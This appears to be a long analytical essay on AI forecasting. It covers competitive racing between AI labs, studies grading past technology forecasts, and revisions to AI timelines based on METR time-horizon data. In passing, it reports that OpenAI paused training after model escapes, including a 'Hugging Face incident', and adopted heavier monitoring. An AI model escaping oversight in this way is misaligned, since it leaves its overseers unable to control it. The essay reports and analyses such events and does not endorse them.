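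The revisions haven't all weakened the policy. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The 2026 versions added public reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of those reports. A change in May 2025 weakened the policy by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. In July 2026 the company reduced the group entitled to see unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people. It gave growth and confidentiality as reasons, not competition.

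### Evidence of restraint

Before 2025, AI developers had little to lose by promising to stop if their models became dangerous, because the models couldn't do much damage. OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* that its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Developers had more to lose by keeping their promises in 2026, so their decisions that year are better evidence of how competition affects safety than any earlier ones.

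In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. In 2022 Gwern had expected big companies to be this cautious, but he was wrong about chatbots. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The restriction is consistent with the racing model, in which a developer with a clear lead can take more precautions. But it covered only who could use Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show that Anthropic slowed development of its next model. On June 9 the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

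OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It paused training again in late September after another escape. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work and effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as Crox measured, the monitoring would set the company back by roughly four weeks, which is a significant sacrifice when rivals are a few months apart or less.

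The release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards since at least August, so the short gap doesn't prove that the company rushed, but it left outsiders almost no time to object.

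Developers are also subject to more shared standards. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Such legal requirements reduce the advantage of rushing because they apply to rivals too, and GovAI says companies' voluntary policies were a foundation for several of them. Companies have resisted other rules, though. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

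### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Willison (2026) reported. Those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

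On September 12, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage, which amounts to a claim that exposure is low. He also promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same. Two months later OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, with METR and three other organisations. So a unilateral step led a rival to copy it, which can't happen in a single-round model.

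Arranging an actual slowdown has been harder. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies within a week of Amodei's essay. The subscribers argued that rivals who agree to slow down break antitrust law, because customers get less for their subscriptions. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

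If the plaintiffs are right, it is legal for a company to slow down alone, which the racing model predicts it won't do, but illegal for companies to agree to slow down together. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman thought work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his Treasury secretary argued that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

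The public statements are weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses, because a company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown that nobody has arranged. An industry-wide slowdown could also protect whichever company is ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before an earlier call to slow down. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its listing while it continued its safety work, and that delay may be a real sacrifice.

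### Racing or ordinary haste

A company with no rivals would still want to release products early, because it has investors to satisfy, salaries to pay and computers that lose value while idle. An anonymous OpenAI employee told the Washington Post that the company had planned the party for one launch before it knew whether the model was safe to release. That seems to reflect a deadline, which a monopoly could also have. Both competition and ordinary haste would be expected to lead to short tests and weaker safety promises, so these alone can't show which is the cause.

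The companies' explanations aren't conclusive, because blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting to impatience and supports the case for rules that would bind those competitors. Former employees have less reason to flatter the company. Nolan (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race. But people who resign in protest aren't typical of the staff, and they can't observe what their employer would have done without rivals.

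A third possible explanation for Anthropic's rewrite is the difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before it dropped the pause commitment, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A promise to pause at a threshold nobody can measure is hard to keep even without competitors. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, but it might have rewritten the policy anyway.

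Unlike an explanation based on ordinary haste, the racing model predicts that companies will take fewer precautions when a rival catches up and more when their lead grows. Checking this would require knowing how many days each AI model was tested, what problems testers had found by the release date, and how large the gap to the nearest rival was at the time. Companies don't publish those records consistently, and outsiders can't measure the true gap because they can't see unreleased models. The outside evaluators now working inside these companies might be able to collect some of this information.

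An agreement among the leading companies would remove much of the danger if rivalry causes it. But if the cause is ordinary haste, they could sign the agreement and keep releasing undertested models, and laws or liability for damage would work better.

### The grade

The warnings were right that companies would weaken their safety commitments. OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in 2026. The warnings were less clearly right about companies' conduct, because monitoring and outside scrutiny have increased and OpenAI has paused work twice. Precautions may still have fallen relative to the danger, since Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A prediction of a race between developers deserves about a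 4 for difficulty on the Arb scale if it was made in 2013, when there was hardly any race to extrapolate from, but no more than a 3 if it was made in 2019 or later.

The mechanism is plausible and partly supported, because developers cite competitive pressure when they explain their own decisions. Nobody has separated its effect from that of ordinary commercial haste. The racing model should have included repeated rounds, which have given companies warnings to react to and precautions to copy. The conditions described by Askell and her co-authors fit the events of 2026 better, since companies quickly copied an easy precaution and have struggled to agree on a more demanding one.

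The size of the effect is unknown. The model's figures of 50 and 67 percent are illustrations that depend on arbitrary inputs, and no disaster of the kind it describes has happened.

The analyses also lack dates. OpenAI's Charter placed the danger late in the development of AGI, and competitive pressure did become most visible in 2025 and 2026, but the Charter gave no year.

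## What larger studies say about forecasting methods

Nine AI cases are a small sample. Studies of forecasts about all kinds of technology cover hundreds of predictions, and a few compare methods directly. Reported accuracy ranges from 3 percent to over 80 percent, and much of that variation comes from how graders scored the predictions.

### One futurist, several scores

Many people have graded the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects almost all technology to improve exponentially. His business partner Peter Diamandis rated them 86 percent accurate, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited. He found 4 correct out of the 59 he could rate, or 7 percent.

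Luu scored predictions as written. Kurzweil had expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Luu marked this prediction wrong because such software was close to useless in 2010, though it now works to some extent and a lenient grader would call the prediction right but late.

Volunteers, many of them LessWrong readers, separately graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019. In Karnofsky's summary, the ten-year predictions received about as many true verdicts as false ones. Of the verdicts on the 20-year predictions, 52 percent were plainly "false" and 12 percent "true". Luu objected to pooling the verdicts, because the volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out as true. But averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so it also cut the share of false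 ones, to about 30 percent. Either way, Kurzweil's 20-year predictions failed far more often than they succeeded.

### Near misses and vague claims

Karnofsky gave Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein much better marks, using Arb's grading of predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He left out Arb's middle category, which combines ambiguous results with near misses. Luu also leaves out ambiguous results but counts near misses as wrong. In the last column of the table, the whole middle category is counted as wrong, which is harsher than Luu's rule.

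| Writer | Right | Wrong | Middle | Karnofsky's rate | Harshest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Near misses therefore explain only a small part of the gap between these writers and Kurzweil. The two graders, Arb and Luu, differ more over what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a claim that society "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Luu would have excluded that claim because nothing could have proved it wrong, and he would also have excluded claims that an existing trend would grow somewhat stronger.

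Karnofsky also looked at the harder claims. Among those that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, leaving out the middle category, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Asimov's record suggests that long-range prediction isn't hopeless even for people who put little work into it, which was Karnofsky's question. Luu wanted to know whether a reader could rely on such predictions, and a success rate below one half is a poor basis for a plan.

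### Knowledge of the field

Besides Kurzweil, Luu took several other names from Wikipedia's list of futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business author Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu contrasted them with industry insiders. Steve Yegge, who had worked at Amazon, scored 50 percent on nine software predictions he made in 2004. Luu was most impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, in which Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. He concluded that detailed knowledge works better than applying one or two big ideas to every subject.

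That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Luu chose the accurate predictors from memory, as he acknowledges. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, which is easier than predicting 20 years ahead. The Microsoft memos gave no dates, so Luu couldn't score them. Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft executive, knew the industry but wrongly said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share. A perfect record can also come from caution. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic.

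Karnofsky thought that modern AI forecasts deserved more trust than Asimov's because the forecasters had spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replied that a long report can still depend on one guess. He pointed out that the probability of transformative AI in Cotra's model was 34 percent if computing stopped getting cheaper after 2025 and 88 percent if it became free, and that the estimate of future prices didn't come from a chip specialist. His general point was right, but the input that proved wrong was algorithmic progress, not chip prices.

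### When experts date human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala sorted the arguments behind such predictions into six types:

- **Causal models** work out a result from the facts that produce it.
- **Non-causal models** extend a trend, such as Moore's law, without explaining it.
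- **The outside view** groups AI with similar past cases and assumes that it will follow the same pattern.
- **Philosophical arguments** hold, for example, that AI is impossible or that it must first overcome some particular problem.
- **Expert authority** asks the reader to trust a specialist's judgement.
- **Non-expert authority** asks the same for a journalist, or for a scientist from another field.

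Armstrong and Sotala couldn't say which type of forecast worked best, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Instead they compared how many years away people thought human-level AI was. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. This suggests that expertise had little influence on the dates, though it doesn't prove that the experts were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found the result unsurprising, since experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.

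Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, which is why video games usually come out fairly close to their announced dates. Insight is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproven, and nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Better AI came partly from grind, in the form of more chips and longer training, so the two kinds of progress are less separate than they looked in 2012.

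### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers", and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

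Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to computing having become steadily cheaper and more capable, a trend that was already clear by 1967. The computing forecasts may also have been easier to make. Muehlhauser points out that there is no baseline for comparison, because nobody recorded what other experts expected at the time.

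Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list. If they meant that 90 to 95 percent of the items would come true, as Muehlhauser thinks, they were far too confident.

### Comparing methods directly

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy, using about 300 forecasts. Only the method and the time span made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate overall, particularly about when something would happen, but experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. A follow-up for the US Defense Department checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that those based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis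 and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with 435 forecasts of at least ten years, covering population, economics, energy and the environment as well as technology. She counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted time span, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late.

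| Method | Successes | Rate | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% | – |

Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test doesn't support this for expert opinion. She tested whether a method was worse than guessing and found no evidence that it was, which doesn't show that it was better. The advantage of quantitative trends over expert opinion and scenarios is statistically significant, but their advantage over models is not. Models had a slightly smaller average timing error, 5.0 years compared with 5.4 for quantitative trends.

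The small number of documents is a bigger problem. All but one, and possibly all, of the expert forecasts that Mullins graded came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16 percent may reflect that report more than experts in general. Only about a third of the events in those forecasts ever happened, compared with about two thirds for quantitative trends, which contradicts the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. One NASA report, with 19 successes out of 28 forecasts, greatly raises the figure for quantitative trends. Without it, the rate drops below 40 percent, about the same as for models.

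Kott and Perconti (2018) report the highest score, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s and early 2000s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

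Kott and Perconti used a generous standard. They counted a forecast as right if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared. They also excluded vague claims and gave partial credit. They report that Fye and colleagues, who used the same timing rule as Mullins, found a success rate of only 14 percent for forecasts more than ten years ahead. The two results are compatible if forecasters often know what is coming but not when. Kott and Perconti didn't count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, and they acknowledge that this is a serious gap.

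### Trends, exponentials and causes

The evidence favours extending a measured series over relying on opinion. This means taking a quantity with a long record, such as the price of computing, and assuming that it will keep changing at about the same rate for a limited time. People who call trend forecasting reliable often mean something different by it than people who call it naive.

The claim that all progress is exponential is much bolder, and Kurzweil's record counts heavily against it. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within a decade. The true figures, according to Luu, were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and a graph of life expectancy since 1950 is close to a straight line. Kurzweil's forecast would have been fairly accurate if he had extended the measured trend.

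Reasoning from causes means working out what drives a trend and what might stop it. Luu recalls that by the late 1990s, lecturers were telling undergraduates that the rapid gains in processor speed couldn't last, while futurists were still extrapolating them. Reasoning from causes also matters when predicting a trend's consequences. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

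*Demand Forecasting* (2012), a guide to predicting sales, recommends statistical models of cause and effect when prior knowledge is strong, the data are reliable and only a few variables matter. It advises against unaided intuition and game theory. Forecasting the cost of a training run comes fairly close to meeting the conditions for a causal model, but the racing model of AI competition doesn't, because it is game theory with inputs that nobody can measure.

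These studies offer little evidence about structural analysis. Mullins accepted only forecasts with a clear time frame, so an undated argument that AI will favour large firms could not have been in her sample. Her "models" were mostly computer simulations of population, resources and the world economy. The studies show that forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, but not that they were more accurate than arguments about ownership or incentives.

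### From technology in general to AI

Three of these studies found computing easier to predict than most other technology, so AI looks like a good subject for trend forecasting. But the 1967 forecasts that proved right were mostly about the spread of machines that already existed. The closest equivalents in AI are chip prices and spending on training, which Cotra forecast fairly well. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is a different problem, with a worse record. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, whereas forecasters of AI benchmarks and contests mostly underestimated progress.

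Forecasts about AI may also stay reliable for a shorter time. In Fye and colleagues' study, technology forecasts succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time up to ten years ahead and much less often beyond that. Mullins found no decline after ten years, but many of the forecasts she studied concerned populations, which change slowly. AI changes much faster than populations or technology in general. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows 32-fold in ten years. At the twelvefold yearly rate that Crox measured, effective compute grows that much in under a year and a half. A trend in AI may therefore stay reliable for much less than ten years, though nobody has tested this on a large sample.

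## How much a recent event should change a long-run view

Forecasters can't ignore the news if a trend in AI stays reliable for only a year or two. But AI releases are so frequent that anyone who revised a thirty-year forecast after each one would never hold a view for long.

If a new model does much better than expected, the result may be noise, a variation that would have occurred anyway, and the long-run forecast should hardly change. The trend may instead have become faster, perhaps because companies are spending more, which would justify a moderate revision. Or progress may have a new cause that played no part in earlier growth. The old record would then be a poor guide, and a new forecast would be needed. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the result first appears.

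### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent in a day, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

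DeepSeek's cost wasn't far off the existing trend. Algorithmic progress was about threefold a year, so performance that cost $100 million in 2023 should have cost about $15 million twenty-one months later. The company's figure was lower, but it left out salaries and earlier experiments, and cheaper chips explain some of the remaining difference.

Investors had mistaken another step in algorithmic progress for a new cause of change. They also assumed that cheaper training would reduce total spending, although it could equally attract more customers and make larger projects worthwhile. Spending kept rising, and by late June Nvidia's shares were at a record high. The news about China mattered for longer, because R1 put a Chinese company close to the frontier and Chinese developers have stayed close since.

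### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The debate about the other two events relies on a measure from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve for each model:

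$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50 percent chance on tasks of length $h$, its time horizon. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and 20 percent of ten-hour tasks.

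The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days (95 percent range 166 to 240). If that continued, it would reach one working month around mid-2029. Growth looked faster in 2024 and early 2025, and that pace would bring the date forward to about 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models.

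### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, many commentators were disappointed, and some thought progress was stalling. ryan_greenblatt's LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was more careful. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Still, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

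GPT-5 disappointed partly because it was compared with o3. Its horizon was about 25 percent longer than o3's after just under four months, when that year's average pace would have made it about 80 percent longer. But o3 had been well above the long-run trend, and progress tends to look slower when measured from an unusually good result.

The apparent slowdown was mostly noise, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of almost five hours in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

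The size of the February jump was uncertain too. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Yet the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which was compatible with anything from almost no improvement on Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold one. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

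### Did the trend speed up?

Results since early 2025 support the faster trend, though less strongly than the raw numbers appear to. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. They cited new models that had stayed on the fast trend, but also METR's switch to a larger set of tasks, on which the trend was steeper.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets. One doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (range 1.02 to 1.39). Switching sets would therefore shorten a measured doubling time of 5.5 months to 4.6 without any change in AI. The new set may be the better measure, but the switch isn't evidence that progress accelerated.

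The time-horizon scale is also uneven at the short end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The easy range can't explain the rapid doubling since then, because above 30 minutes the scale behaves roughly as METR assumed.

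The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any model's exact time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis treated uncertainty about how long tasks take people, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A faster trend is also plausible because developers began using much more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at about the time growth appeared to speed up. The evidence favours a real increase in the growth rate, but a smaller one than the headline figures imply.

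### An illustration of weighting by precision

A standard way to combine an old estimate with a new one is to average them, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error (the typical size of its error). The numbers below are invented, but they resemble the growth rates and the gap of nearly twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's biological anchors forecast.

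Suppose past data put growth in effective compute at 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.5-fold, with a standard error of 0.10. A new year then shows 1.0, or tenfold, with a standard error of 0.20. The precisions are 100 and 25, so the weight of the new year is

$w = \dfrac{25}{100 + 25} = 0.2$

and the new estimate is

$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.64$

Crossing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the old rate and about 19 at the new estimate. The forecaster moves the date three years earlier, even though growth in the latest year was almost twice as high as expected.

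This is sensible if the same rate produced all the data. But if the rate really did jump to 1.0 and stays there, the estimate rises to 0.70 after two years and 0.78 after four. It is still only 0.89 after twelve years, by which time the whole gap has closed. The rule reacts too slowly because it still uses data from before the change to estimate the present rate.

The rule also gives the new year a weight of 0.2 however surprising the result is. With these errors, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.45 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so a forecaster who sees one should suspect that the rate has changed. Suppose she had put the chance of a change at 10 percent beforehand, and thought a changed rate might lie well above or below the old one (a standard deviation of 0.5). The new year raises that chance to about 20 percent and her estimate of the rate to 0.70, so the gap would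 take 17 years to close. If she had started at 50 percent, the chance would rise to 69 percent and her estimate to 0.85, and the gap would take 14 years.

Her opinion about whether something had changed therefore moves the date as much as the new data do. That opinion has to come mostly from outside the series, for example from knowing that AI companies have started to use AI for their own research. So even a forecast built on trends needs structural analysis.

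### How published timelines moved

AI researchers' forecasts barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved much earlier within a year. The date by which they gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 a year later. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

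The main forecast moved by about one year over six years that included GPT-3, then by 13 years over the next year, which included ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT was only a modest technical advance, so the researchers were probably responding late to several years of progress they had underrated, though publicity may have played a part. Question wording doesn't explain the change, because although it can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, the two surveys asked the question in the same ways.

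Professional forecasters have remained cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The institute also asked how long a task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The record when it asked was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, which implies a doubling about every six and a half months. This is close to METR's long-run rate and much slower than the recent one, so the panel gave the recent speed-up little weight. Applying the precision rule would have the same result when the earlier record is long. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour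 tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who published *AI 2027* in 2025, have revised their forecasts much more often. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The table covers two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AIs do its research than have the best human team in the world without AI.

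| Date | The team's judgement |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier, but little changed |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

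The team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Someone who had ignored both revisions would have ended up with about the same dates. Sensible revisions should reverse direction about half the time, so this reversal doesn't prove that the team overreacted.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their team's own scenario and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in 2025, which they later raised to about 75 percent. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Even at 65 percent, the scenario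 was much closer over one year than most forecasts in this field, but the steps that matter most are still to come.

### A possible new driver

The November 2026 revision followed a report on a single company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself.

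If that is right, AI's help with AI research is a new driver of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how large that help must be. If better methods used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute still grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If both matter equally and the amount of computing is fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work.

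Cotra's range is four to nine, and she raises it to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12. Better AI should then speed up research further, so she thinks a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

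The *AI 2027* team nevertheless said the report influenced its new dates more than any other single factor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the team took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team then kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7 figure, and these gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

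That step treats a rough estimate as exact. When a model assigns a probability below 4 percent to something that seems to have happened, either the estimate is too high or the model is wrong, and the few runs that match the event are a poor guide either way. The team's simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, deserve more trust.

A large revision was still reasonable. Researchers had expected AI to speed up AI research long before METR looked for it, so the starting probability of a change was well above 10 percent. The size of the revision depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen in full.

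### Normal technology or a fast takeoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages, each with its own delays: advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. A hospital or bank can't safely hand over decisions just because a model scores well on a test, and firms learn what works only by using the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

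Evidence from real work gives their argument considerable support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November, adding longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This didn't surprise Kapoor. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can check a choice of research direction that way.

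OpenAI's own research shows similar unevenness. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents data on how the company's staff use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extended METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 and got a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That was 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

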